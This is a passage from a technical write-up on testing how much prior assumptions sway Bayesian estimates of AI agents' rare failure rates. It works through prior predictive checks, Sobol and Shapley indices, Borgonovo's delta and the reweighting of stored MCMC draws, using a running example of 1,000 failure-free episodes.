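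Ranges from experts have more justification, provided that the analyst asks for the right quantity. The range for a hyperparameter should describe how far defensible priors differ from one another, whereas an expert's interval for the failure rate θ describes uncertainty that belongs inside one prior. Sampling across experts, as Murray and colleagues do, blends the experts' disagreement into a single distribution. This is useful for a headline estimate but hides which experts drive it. Computing the output separately for each expert's prior keeps the disagreement visible. Murray and colleagues also explore language models as substitutes for scarce experts, after checking them against human answers. Close agreement between such models would be weak grounds for a narrow range, since they may share errors.

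Records of earlier systems are another source, and they can be combined with expert judgement. Salsbury and colleagues take the prior for the established treatment from past trials and ask experts only about the new one. An AI evaluator could likewise use past failure rates for existing agents and ask experts how much the new agent might differ. Relying on past rates alone is risky because AI systems change quickly. METR's estimates have grown exponentially across successive releases, so a range that covers every earlier system may not cover the next one.

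### Simulating data from the prior

A prior predictive check tests whether a proposed prior, or a corner of a proposed range, is believable. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) describes the steps. The analyst first decides which results would be too extreme to expect, then draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a data set from each draw, and counts how often the simulated results are extreme. Gelman and colleagues say that experts often find it easier to judge measurable results than parameters. An engineer, for instance, may well have a view on how likely an agent is to complete 1,000 episodes without failing.

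For the beta priors, formulas can replace the simulation:

| Prior | Probability of no failures in 1,000 | Probability of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 90% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.8% | 80% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 63% | 2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 93% | 2% |

A team that expected the agent to do well but wasn't sure of a clean record could drop the first two priors, or keep Beta(1, 1) only as a deliberately pessimistic case. The check also reveals bad combinations of values. A prior mean of 0.1% and a prior strength of 0.1 may each look reasonable, but together they imply a 99.8% chance of a clean record before the test begins. The team should answer these questions before it sees the results, because a clean record tends to look likely in hindsight.

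The check matters most for models in log-odds, where a prior's shape is hard to picture. If the log-odds have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, give the prior this implies for the probability:

$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac{\left(\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^2}{2s^2}\right]\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

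The last factor grows without limit near 0 and 1. When s is large, the exponential term offsets this growth only when θ is extremely close to 0 or 1, so the density peaks near both ends and is low in the middle. The formula gives the middle two columns below, and numerical integration gives the posterior means after 1,000 clean episodes.

| Standard deviation of log-odds | Prior probability that θ is below 1% or above 99% | Prior probability that θ is below one in 1,000 | Posterior mean |
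|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | practically zero | 0.53% |
| 1.81 | 1.1% | 0.007% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 13% | 1.1% | 0.085% |
| 25 | 85% | 39% | 0.004% |

A prior standard deviation of 25, which an analyst might choose to express ignorance, implies that the agent almost always fails or almost never does. A seemingly modest standard deviation of 1 nearly excludes the low failure rates that the test was meant to demonstrate. With that prior, the posterior mean after a test with no failures is 0.53%, which is higher than the rule of three's upper limit of 0.3%.

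Newman and colleagues recommend a normal prior with a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, to approximate a uniform prior. The match is good in the middle of the range but poor in the tail, where rare failures lie. There, the normal prior gives rates below one in 1,000 only a fourteenth of the probability that a uniform prior would, and the posterior mean is twice as high.

Adding explanatory variables widens the distribution again. Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from logistic regressions with 2, 4 and 15 yes-or-no variables, giving every coefficient a normal prior with standard deviation 1. The average simulated outcome was well spread out with 2 variables but piled up near 0 or 1 with 15. To counter this, Newman and colleagues divide a variance of π²/3 equally among the coefficients, including the intercept. With 15 standardised variables, each coefficient's prior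 has a standard deviation of about 0.45.

Simulation is impossible for a prior that is flat over the whole number line, because its total weight is infinite. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) suggests replacing it with a normal distribution that has a very large standard deviation. For log-odds, that would again produce a bathtub-shaped prior on the probability, with most of the weight near 0 and 1.

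Once results exist, a formal test can flag values that conflict with them. For an observation y with variance σ² and a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance τ₀², *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) gives the p-value

$$2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{|y-\mu_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau_0^2}}\right)\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose an agent fails 20 times in 1,000 episodes, which is −3.9 in log-odds. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a p-value of about 0.00015, a clear conflict, while a standard deviation of 3 gives 0.20. The test is unavailable after a clean record, since the observed log-odds are then minus infinity. Using it to choose the ranges also uses the data twice, so it works better as a warning than as a filter.

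### Priors on groups and priors above them

Suppose a hierarchical model covers ten kinds of work, and the log-odds of failure for each kind come from a normal distribution with centre μ and spread τ. The prior hyperparameters are the fixed numbers in the top-level priors on μ and τ. Varying only those numbers leaves the group-level prior normal, and a normal distribution makes it improbable that nine kinds are safe and the tenth is dangerous. An analyst who worries about such an outlier can use a Student t distribution instead, which makes outliers more probable. Its degrees of freedom then become another hyperparameter, and at large values the t distribution is nearly normal.

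Varying the top level is usually enough if the output is an average over the kinds of work tested. If the output concerns the worst kind, or one that nobody has tested, the group-level shape matters too. In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025) face a related choice in physical models and group a parameter with its hyperparameters to measure the influence of the whole assumption. Grouping the top-level and group-level choices in the same way would show whether the pooling assumption matters, while keeping them separate would show which number the analyst most needs to determine precisely.

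The spread τ needs special care because a few groups provide little information about it. Even if the evaluator knew three groups' rates exactly, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed spread. With ten groups, it would run from 0.69 to 1.8 times the observed spread. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families but only three suites, so the data could support an estimate of the spread between families, but an estimate of the spread between suites would depend mostly on the prior. Groups without any failures provide even less information.

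This uncertainty affects predictions for new kinds of work. If the median failure rate is one in 1,000, the average rate for a new kind is about 1.1 in 1,000 when τ is 0.5, but about 6 in 1,000 when τ is 2. Under a half-normal prior on τ with a scale of 0.5, one of the scales in the worked example by Luettgau and colleagues, the probability that τ exceeds 2 is 0.006%, but with a scale of 2 it is 32%. With few groups, it is therefore safer to fix τ at several values, compute the output at each, and publish the curve next to the estimate.

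The same difficulty arises within a single task. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* considers fitting a distribution of human completion times to public data with one figure per task, and expects the results to be "very prior-driven".

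## Measuring each assumption's share with Sobol indices

After choosing an output and a range for each hyperparameter, an analyst can vary the hyperparameters and see how much the output changes. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the output's variance among the hyperparameters that cause it.

An output has a variance only if the hyperparameters have probability distributions. Darges and colleagues give each hyperparameter a uniform distribution over its range and treat the hyperparameters as independent. These distributions only set how much weight each candidate prior gets in the comparison, and are not used to compute any posterior.

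### How the variance divides

Let F(ξ) be the output and ξᵢ one of the d hyperparameters. If ξᵢ stays at one value while all the others vary, the output has some average, written E[F | ξᵢ], and some variance around it. The total variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(F)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[F\mid \xi_i]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(F\mid \xi_i)\big].$$

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, illustrate the first term with a scatterplot. Plot the output against ξᵢ, cut the horizontal axis into narrow bins and average the output in each bin. The more those averages differ, the more ξᵢ matters by itself. Dividing their variance by the total gives the first-order Sobol index:

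$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[F\mid \xi_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

This is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone could settle the value of ξᵢ.

Hyperparameters can also act jointly. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, writes the function as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on. Each term averages to zero over any of its own inputs. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. With eight hyperparameters there are 255 such terms, so analysts rarely compute them all. They usually compute the total Sobol index instead:

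$$T_i=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(F\mid \xi_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Here ξ with the subscript ~i means every hyperparameter except ξᵢ. The total index of ξᵢ is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed all the other hyperparameters. It equals the first-order index of ξᵢ plus the shares from every interaction that involves ξᵢ.

A high first-order index suggests that determining ξᵢ more precisely would be a good use of research time. A total index near zero means that the analyst can fix ξᵢ anywhere in its range with little effect on the output. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify fixing ξᵢ, because the hyperparameter might still affect the output through interactions with others.

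### The running example by hand

If the prior has mean m and strength c, the posterior mean failure rate after 1,000 clean episodes is cm/(c + 1000). Suppose the analysts agree that m lies between 0 and 0.02 and c between 1 and 19. Beta(0.1, 9.9) is then at the centre of these ranges and Beta(0.01, 0.99) is on the edge. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) are far outside because their means are 0.5.

The c in the denominator changes the output by less than 2%, so the output is close to 1000mc failures per million episodes. The average of m is 0.01 and the average of c is 10. A uniform distribution has a variance of its width squared divided by 12, which is 0.0000333 for m and 27 for c. Expanding the product around the averages gives

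$$1000mc=100+10{,}000(m-0.01)+10(c-10)+1000(m-0.01)(c-10).$$

| Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| m alone | 3,333 | 0.48 |
| c alone | 2,700 | 0.39 |
| Interaction | 900 | 0.13 |
| Total | 6,933 | 1.00 |

The total index is 0.61 for m and 0.52 for c. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Keeping c in the denominator would change each index by less than 0.01.

Settling the prior mean m would therefore remove about 48% of the variance, and settling the strength c would remove about 39%. The two interact because the strength matters more when the prior mean is high, and changing c has no effect when m is zero.

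The output averages 100 failures per million, with a standard deviation of 83. In the earlier chain of calculations, that corresponds to an expected annual loss of about $50,000, with a standard deviation of $42,000 due only to the choice of prior.

### Estimating the indices by sampling

Most models have no formula to expand. An analyst could fix one hyperparameter, average the output over many values of the others, and repeat this for many fixed values, but N values at each level would need N² evaluations. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), which models infection risk, uses a standard scheme that reduces the number to N(d + 2). Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe the same scheme. It has four steps:

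1. Draw N random combinations of the d hyperparameters and store them as the rows of a matrix A. Draw another N and store them as B.
2. For each hyperparameter i, copy A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call the result Aᵢ.
3. Compute the output for every row of A, B and the d mixed matrices.
4. Estimate the variance V from the outputs for A and B, and the indices from

$$S_i\approx\frac{1}{NV}\sum_{v=1}^{N}F(B)_v\big[F(A_i)_v-F(A)_v\big],\qquad T_i\approx\frac{1}{2NV}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[F(A)_v-F(A_i)_v\big]^2.$$

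With N = 1,000 and eight hyperparameters, the scheme needs 10,000 evaluations.

The formulas rely on which inputs matching rows share. A row of B and the matching row of Aᵢ share only the value of ξᵢ, so any correlation between their outputs comes from ξᵢ. A row of A and the matching row of Aᵢ differ only in ξᵢ, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed.

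Suppose a row of A has m = 0.004 and c = 15, and the matching row of B has m = 0.016 and c = 5. The outputs are 60 and 80 failures per million. Replacing only m in A's row with B's value gives 240, and replacing only c gives 20. For the total index, this row contributes (60 − 240)²/2 = 16,200 for m and (60 − 20)²/2 = 800 for c. For the first-order index, it contributes 80 × (240 − 60) = 14,400 for m and 80 × (20 − 60) = −3,200 for c. Over many rows, the average contributions to the total index approach 4,233 for m and 3,600 for c, and those to the first-order index approach 3,333 for m and 2,700 for c.

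Single rows are very noisy, and even with 1,000 random rows the standard error of each first-order index in this example is roughly 0.05, so the sample might not rank m above c. Puy and colleagues' software offers four estimators for first-order indices and eight for total indices, and the choice of estimator affects the error. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that a first-order estimator of the form above is accurate when the index is small. For functions whose behaviour the analyst doesn't know, Puy and colleagues also recommend quasi-random points, which cover the ranges more evenly than random ones.

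MCMC adds another source of noise, because each evaluation of F is an estimate. If every output in the example had an independent computational error with a standard deviation of 20 failures per million, a hyperparameter with no influence would appear to have a total index of about 0.05. The pathogen study has the same problem because its simulation is random, so it averages K runs at every parameter set. This reduces the noise but requires K times as many simulation runs.

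The analyst can fit a surrogate, a fast function that imitates F, to a smaller number of real evaluations and use it to supply the thousands needed. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, fitted surrogates to 50, 100 and 200 values of a standard test function. The surrogates had predictivity coefficients of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction. The largest sample gave sensitivity estimates of satisfactory accuracy, and precision fell quickly as the surrogates got worse. Panin warns that the error in an index depends on the surrogate's error in a complicated way, so a good cross-validation score doesn't directly measure the indices' accuracy. Reweighting can also make real evaluations of F much faster, since it avoids a new fit for each prior.

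### Ranges and scales change the ranking

The indices depend on choices unrelated to the evaluation results. The table below shows how the indices change when the running example's data and model stay the same but the ranges, the distributions or the output vary.

| Version | m alone | c alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| m from 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
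| m from 0 to 0.02, but most likely near 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Logarithm of the output | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Whether the output exceeds 200 per million | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Halving the width of the range for m reverses the ranking, and so does keeping the original range but replacing the uniform distribution with a triangular one that peaks at 0.01. An analyst who reported that "the prior strength matters most" would partly be reporting how confident the team felt about the prior mean. The ranking can still be useful if the ranges come from evidence, but it means very little if they come from a convention such as 50% either side of a nominal value.

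Hart and Gremaud developed a check for this. It searches for the changes to the input distributions that most raise or lower a Sobol index, and reweights the existing outputs to compute the new indices, so it needs no further model runs. They tried it on a model of how a contaminant spreads, with nine inputs that each varied within 30% of a nominal value. The strength of the source had the largest total index under the original distributions but fell to fifth under the least favourable change. Three other inputs had little influence under every change the search considered, so the finding that they hardly mattered was much more robust than the choice of most influential input.

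The indices also depend on the scale of the output. Taking logarithms turns the product mc into a sum, log m + log c, so the interaction disappears. The variance of log m is 1 and that of log c is 0.49, so their shares are 0.67 and 0.33. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) states that, in general, Sobol indices stay the same only when the output is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it. Failures per million and dollars of expected loss therefore give identical indices in the running example, but a failure rate and its logarithm do not. The untransformed rate suits a decision that depends on expected harm, while the logarithm suits a team that wants to know the rate to the nearest power of ten.

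When a decision rule has a fixed limit, the relevant output is whether F exceeds it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes Sobol indices for such yes-or-no outputs, which replace F with 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. In the running example, about 14% of the priors in the ranges put the mean failure rate above 200 per million. Half of the variance in the yes-or-no output comes from the interaction, since the limit is exceeded only when m and c are both fairly high. The total indices are 0.76 and 0.74, so using only the first-order indices would underestimate the influence of both hyperparameters. Monteiro and colleagues also note that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² random samples, or 100,000 if one prior in 1,000 puts F above the limit.

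Rewriting the prior in terms of different parameters can change the indices even when the output stays the same. In terms of the shape parameters, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + 1000). Suppose an analyst varies a from 0 to 0.38 and b from 1 to 19, independently. The total index of b is then about 0.0001, and a accounts for nearly all the variance. Since a equals mc, the number of imaginary failures in the prior, this version shows that the team is disagreeing about one number. But the new ranges also allow priors that the old ones excluded, such as the one with a = 0.38 and b = 1, which has a mean of 28%.

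### Hyperparameters that depend on each other

If an analyst keeps the original set of priors and rewrites each one in terms of a and b, the two parameters are dependent, with a correlation of about 0.61, because a stronger prior raises both. The first-order index of a is then close to 1 and that of b is about 0.39, so they add up to more than 1 and cannot be shares of the variance. The total index of b is practically zero, which is below its first-order index and would be impossible with independent inputs.

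Both figures for b are correct. An analyst who learns b also learns something about a, and so about the output, but once a is known, b adds almost nothing. Monteiro and colleagues explain that when inputs are dependent, there is more than one way to decompose the variance, so a Sobol index can no longer be read as a percentage of variance explained.

Shapley effects restore a set of shares that add up to 1. They borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players who produced it together. Let v(u) be the fraction of variance explained by a set u of hyperparameters. The Shapley effect of one hyperparameter is the average increase in v when it joins the set, taken over every order in which the hyperparameters could join. For two hyperparameters this reduces to

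$$\mathrm{Sh}_1=\tfrac12\Big[v(1)+\big(v(1,2)-v(2)\big)\Big].$$

In the running example, the Shapley effects are about 0.81 for a and 0.19 for b. For the independent inputs m and c, they are 0.55 and 0.45, because the interaction is split equally between the two. Iooss and Prieur show that the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices when inputs are independent, but may lie outside that range when they are dependent.

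The Shapley effect of 0.19 for b needs careful interpretation, because an input can have a positive Shapley effect without appearing in the model. Iooss and Prieur give an example in which the output equals one input, and a second input, absent from the model, has a correlation of ρ with the first. The second input receives a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. Monteiro and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that Shapley effects can't separate the influence of interactions from the influence of dependence between inputs. The total index of b shows more clearly whether b can be fixed at one value, given a.

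*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives an estimator that needs N(d + 1) evaluations for d inputs, whether or not the inputs are dependent. With N = 1,000 and eight hyperparameters, that is 9,000 evaluations. Dependence complicates the sampling, however, because the analyst must be able to draw some inputs conditional on the values of others.

In prior sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses the distribution of the hyperparameters and can often keep them independent by using quantities that can sensibly vary separately, such as m and c. Sometimes a constraint makes this impossible. For example, the weights on three experts' priors must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the other two. Treating the weights as a single group is then simpler than dividing their share of the variance among them.

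### Skewed outputs and negligible variances

Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty if the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Disagreements about rare failures often span several powers of ten, which can easily skew the output. Suppose the prior mean m could be anywhere from one in a million to 0.1, with equal probability for each power of ten, while c still ranges from 1 to 19. Only 6% of the draws have m above 0.05, but they account for 75% of the output's mean square. In a sample of 1,000 rows, about 60 would largely determine the indices.

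The first-order indices are 0.75 for m and 0.04 for c, but they mainly reflect disagreements near the top of the range. A different sample or a slightly different upper limit could change the variance considerably. Recomputing the indices without the few largest outputs would reveal this sensitivity, and taking logarithms usually reduces it.

A large index can also describe a variation too small to matter. If the 1,000 episodes had contained five failures, the posterior mean would be

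$$\frac{cm+5}{c+1000}=0.005+\frac{c(m-0.005)}{c+1000}.$$

Under the original ranges for m and c, the first-order index of m would be 0.68, higher than the 0.48 after a clean record. But the output's standard deviation would be only 70 failures per million, or 1.4% of its average of 5,050, compared with 83% after the clean record. The data would have made the whole prior nearly irrelevant, yet a reader who saw only the indices could conclude that the prior mean had become more important. An analyst should therefore always publish the output's average and standard deviation next to its Sobol indices.

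### Changing one assumption at a time

A simpler check is to change one hyperparameter slightly while holding the others at their starting values. At the centre of the running example's ranges, the output rises by 10,000 failures per million for each unit of m and by 10 for each unit of c. This difference is due only to the units, and multiplying each slope by its hyperparameter's standard deviation gives 58 for m and 52 for c, which agrees with the first-order indices. However, the check doesn't detect the interaction at the centre, and at m = 0 it would show no effect from c.

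Analysts of Bayesian networks commonly use slopes of this kind. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) illustrates their weakness with a network of two medical tests and a disease. Changing just one test's probability of being positive barely affects the probability of disease (the slopes are 0.015 and 0.060), but raising both tests' probabilities together increases it steeply.

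Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli then compared slopes with Sobol indices in a larger network, COVID-MEASURES, which has 15 variables and 588 probabilities. They built it from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the pandemic. The output was the probability that a respondent expects serious economic consequences for their country. They treated 55 of the probabilities as uncertain, giving each a beta distribution with its original value as the mean and a variance of 0.02.

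The probability with the second-largest slope, 0.168, had Sobol indices of only about 10⁻⁴. Across the network, slopes had a rank correlation of 0.507 with first-order indices and 0.461 with total indices. Taken at face value, these results mean that checking one assumption at a time would often lead analysts to focus on the wrong ones.

However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. The output is linear in each of the 55 probabilities when the others are fixed. If they vary independently around their original values, the variance due to one of them alone is its squared slope times its variance. For a slope of 0.168 and a variance of 0.02, that is about 0.00056. An index of 10⁻⁴ would then require a total variance above 5, but the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. Since all 55 have the same variance, the first-order indices should also rank them in the same order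 as the slopes. The probability identified as most influential also differs between the article's text and its main table.

So the two correlations are weak evidence of how often simple checks fail. The medical example is more convincing because it depends only on an interaction. The article's method is still relevant to networks that link AI capabilities to harm, because it computes Sobol indices from the network's structure without random sampling. It took seconds on the eight networks tested. For each combination of values of a node's parents, the method allows only one uncertain probability, because the node's probabilities must sum to 1 and would otherwise be dependent.

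### Groups of assumptions and the form of the model

When an assumption involves several numbers, an analyst may want one index for all of them. Portone and colleagues define a grouped first-order index like the one for a single input, but with the whole group held fixed while everything else varies. This index includes interactions within the group, and the grouped total index adds interactions between the group and the remaining inputs. The analyst estimates both indices by swapping all of a group's columns between A and B at once, so the amount of computation depends on the number of groups, not the number of hyperparameters.

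In the running example, grouping m and c lets us compare the prior with the assumption that the episodes are independent. Suppose that, because of clustering, the 1,000 clean episodes are worth only n independent ones, where n is equally likely to be any value from 200 to 1,000. The output is then cm/(c + n). The group has a first-order index of about 0.64, n has one of about 0.21, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.15. The prior is still the larger source of disagreement, but a team that varied only the prior would miss over a third of the variance.

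Portone and colleagues measure uncertainty about a model's form by replacing a doubtful assumption with a flexible expression and treating that expression's parameters as a group. They prove that two such expressions give similar indices if their effects on the output's variance are similar. This is reassuring because there is rarely one correct way to write down a doubt about a model.

A choice between two fixed forms, such as a normal or a Student t distribution for group-level failure rates, can enter the analysis as a switch. If one form has probability p and the average output differs by D between the forms, the switch alone contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². For a difference of 100 failures per million, that is 2,500 when p is 0.5 and 900 when p is 0.1. A low index for the switch may therefore mean only that the analyst gave one of the forms a low probability.

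Dependence between groups causes the same problems as dependence between single inputs. In one of Portone and colleagues' examples, fitting a model to data made two groups dependent, and one group's total index rose above 1. They suggest that a small total index can still be interpreted to mean that the output can be approximated well without that group.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions of the output instead of variances. Let f(y) be the density of the output when all hyperparameters vary, and f(y | ξᵢ) its density when ξᵢ stays at one value. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the values of ξᵢ:

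$$\delta_i=\frac12\,E_{\xi_i}\left[\int\big|f(y)-f(y\mid \xi_i)\big|\,dy\right]$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If both distributions have densities, it equals half the area between them. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) uses this distance to extend delta to outputs that have no density, such as a yes-or-no decision.

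Delta lies between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) notes that delta is zero if the output doesn't depend on the input, and that it remains usable when the inputs depend on one another. According to *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024), it also stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the outputs. In the running example, delta is about 0.43 for m and 0.36 for c, whether the output is the failure rate or its logarithm. A cyber-risk study in a later section uses delta for its sensitivity analysis.

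The deltas don't add up to 1, so they can rank the hyperparameters but aren't shares of a total. Delta still depends on the hyperparameters' ranges, and when hyperparameters are dependent, one's delta can reflect another's effect, as b's reflected a's. Estimating delta also requires estimating entire densities, which generally takes more evaluations than estimating a variance.

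## Reweighting one fitted model to many priors

Computing Sobol indices with a new Markov chain for every prior usually takes too much computation. In the epidemic model that Darges and colleagues analysed, one chain took 151,000 steps, and each step required solving a system of differential equations at least once. With eight hyperparameters, running 10,000 chains of that length would mean solving the system at least 1.5 billion times, and the analyst would have to check every chain for convergence.

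Reweighting needs only one chain, run under one prior. The analyst stores the draws and weights each one so that together they represent the posterior under another prior. This works because changing the prior does not change the test results or the likelihood.

### The weight formula

Let π₀(θ) be the density of the base prior, which the chain uses, and $\pi_\xi(\theta)$ the density of another prior with hyperparameters ξ. Each posterior is the likelihood L(θ) times the prior, divided by a constant P that makes the total equal one. The ratio of the new posterior to the base posterior is therefore

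$$\frac{L(\theta)\,\pi_\xi(\theta)/P_\xi}{L(\theta)\,\pi_0(\theta)/P_0}=\frac{P_0}{P_\xi}\cdot\frac{\pi_\xi(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)}.$$

The likelihood cancels. The two constants are hard to compute, but they are the same for every draw, so dividing by the sum of the weights removes them. With M draws θ₁, …, θ_M from the base posterior, the output under the new prior is approximately

$$F(\xi)\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,q(\theta_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{\pi_\xi(\theta_i)}{\pi_0(\theta_i)}.$$

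Here q is the quantity to average. Setting q = θ gives the mean failure rate. Setting q to 1 when θ exceeds a limit and to 0 otherwise gives the probability of exceeding that limit. To get the posterior variance of q, the analyst computes the weighted mean of q² and subtracts the square of the weighted mean of q.

Suppose an evaluator has analysed the running example's 1,000 clean episodes with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and a colleague asks what the uniform prior would have given. The uniform density divided by the Beta(0.5, 0.5) density is about $3.14\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. The table below uses five draws instead of a whole chain, taken at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the base posterior.

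| Draw (failures per million) | Ratio of prior densities | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.009 | 3% |
| 74 | 0.027 | 10% |
| 227 | 0.047 | 17% |
| 537 | 0.073 | 27% |
| 1,352 | 0.115 | 43% |

The plain average of the five draws is 440 failures per million, and the weighted average is 766. The exact posterior means are 500 and 998. Both estimates are too low because the five draws miss the upper tail. With 10,000 independent draws, the weighted average would have a standard error of about 17 per million, compared with 10 for the same number of fresh draws from the new posterior. Reweighting therefore needs about 2.7 times as many draws for the same precision here, but it doesn't require running a new chain.

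In a hierarchical model, the weights depend only on the top level. For example, changing the prior on the spread τ between groups doesn't change the likelihood or the groups' shared distribution, so both cancel out of the weights, and the analyst needs only the stored draws of τ. If the base prior is half-normal with a scale of 2 and the new one has a scale of 0.5, the ratio of the new prior density to the base density is $4e^{-1.875\tau^2}$. This ratio is 3.7 for a draw with τ = 0.2 and 0.002 for one with τ = 2. If a developer published its draws, an outside reviewer could try a different prior in seconds without the developer's data or code.

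If the analyst also changes the likelihood, for instance by allowing for clustered failures, the old and new likelihoods no longer cancel in the weights. Each weight must then include the new likelihood divided by the old one, so the analyst has to compute both at every stored draw.

### A base prior that covers the others

Reweighting can only change how much each existing draw counts. If few draws from the base posterior fall in the region where the new posterior is concentrated, those few have to represent that region. Darges and colleagues therefore run their chain under a covering prior, which belongs to the same family as the candidate priors but is broad enough that its high-probability region contains theirs.

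For normal priors, this mostly means choosing a central mean and a large variance. In the epidemic model, three of the prior means ranged from −2.25 to −0.75 and the prior variances from 0.5 to 1.5. The covering prior for those three parameters had a mean of −1.5 and a variance of 4. The fourth parameter's prior mean ranged from −15 to −5, and its covering prior had a mean of −10 and a variance of 9.

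That last prior did not fully cover the candidates. Its central 95% runs from −15.9 to −4.1, while that of a candidate centred on −15 with a variance of 1.5 extends down to −17.4. The weights are still bounded, because a normal density divided by a wider one can't grow without limit. For this parameter, the ratio never exceeds about 19.

It is easier to choose a bad prior to fit when the parameter is a failure rate. The uniform prior covers very small failure rates poorly, even though it looks as broad as a prior on a probability can be. After 1,000 clean episodes, only 0.1% of its posterior lies below one in a million, compared with 53% under Beta(0.1, 9.9). Reweighting from the uniform prior to Beta(0.1, 9.9) would therefore require about one draw in a thousand to represent more than half of the new posterior. A covering prior for the running example must put plenty of weight near zero,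 so Beta(0.1, 9.9) covers Beta(1, 1) far better than Beta(1, 1) covers Beta(0.1, 9.9). No prior can cover a range of prior means that includes zero, because a beta prior collapses onto a failure rate of zero as its mean approaches zero. The analyst would have to start the range slightly above zero.

A covering prior can also be too broad, so that most draws fall where no candidate posterior has much probability. Darges and colleagues chose theirs empirically, judging each choice by its effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. They list a systematic method as future work.

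### The algorithm

The inputs to the algorithm are the likelihood, the family of candidate priors, the covering prior, the quantity q, the number of draws M and a list of N hyperparameter settings. Darges and colleagues used 1,000 settings and chose them by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts each hyperparameter's range into 1,000 equal slices, uses every slice exactly once and combines the slices of different hyperparameters at random. The settings therefore cover each range more evenly than purely random ones. The algorithm's 13 lines amount to five steps:

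1. Run one chain under the covering prior and keep M draws (line 1). Some are repeats, because the chain stays where it is when it rejects a candidate.
2. For each distinct draw, compute and store q, the density of the covering prior, and the density of each of the N candidate priors (lines 2–8).
3. For each candidate prior, combine the stored numbers with the weight formula to get the output (lines 9–11).
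4. Fit a surrogate to the N settings and their outputs (line 12).
5. Compute the first-order and total Sobol indices of the surrogate (line 13).

The first step takes nearly all the computation. In the epidemic model, the second step required evaluating up to 150 million prior densities, but each is a short formula, whereas every iteration of the chain in the first step required solving the differential equations.

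The analyst could skip the surrogate by reweighting the draws to each of the roughly 10,000 priors the usual sampling scheme needs. Darges and colleagues advise against this because the reweighted outputs contain sampling error, which can make the indices inaccurate.

### Polynomial chaos

Darges and colleagues used two kinds of surrogate. Both have exact formulas for their Sobol indices, so the last step needs no random sampling. The first, a polynomial chaos expansion, represents the output as a sum of polynomials in the hyperparameters. The polynomials are chosen so that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different ones averages to zero.

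The running example shows how the indices follow. Rescale the prior mean m and strength c to run from −1 to 1 by writing m = 0.01 + 0.01x and c = 10 + 9y. After 1,000 clean episodes, the output in failures per million is close to

$$1000mc=100+100x+90y+90xy.$$

The average of x² is 1/3, so the standardised polynomials are √3x, √3y and 3xy. Their coefficients are 57.7, 52.0 and 30, and the squared coefficients are 3,333, 2,700 and 900, the same variances as in the earlier hand calculation. The first-order index of a hyperparameter is the sum of squared coefficients for terms that contain only that hyperparameter, divided by the sum for all terms except the constant. For the total index, the numerator includes every term that contains the hyperparameter.

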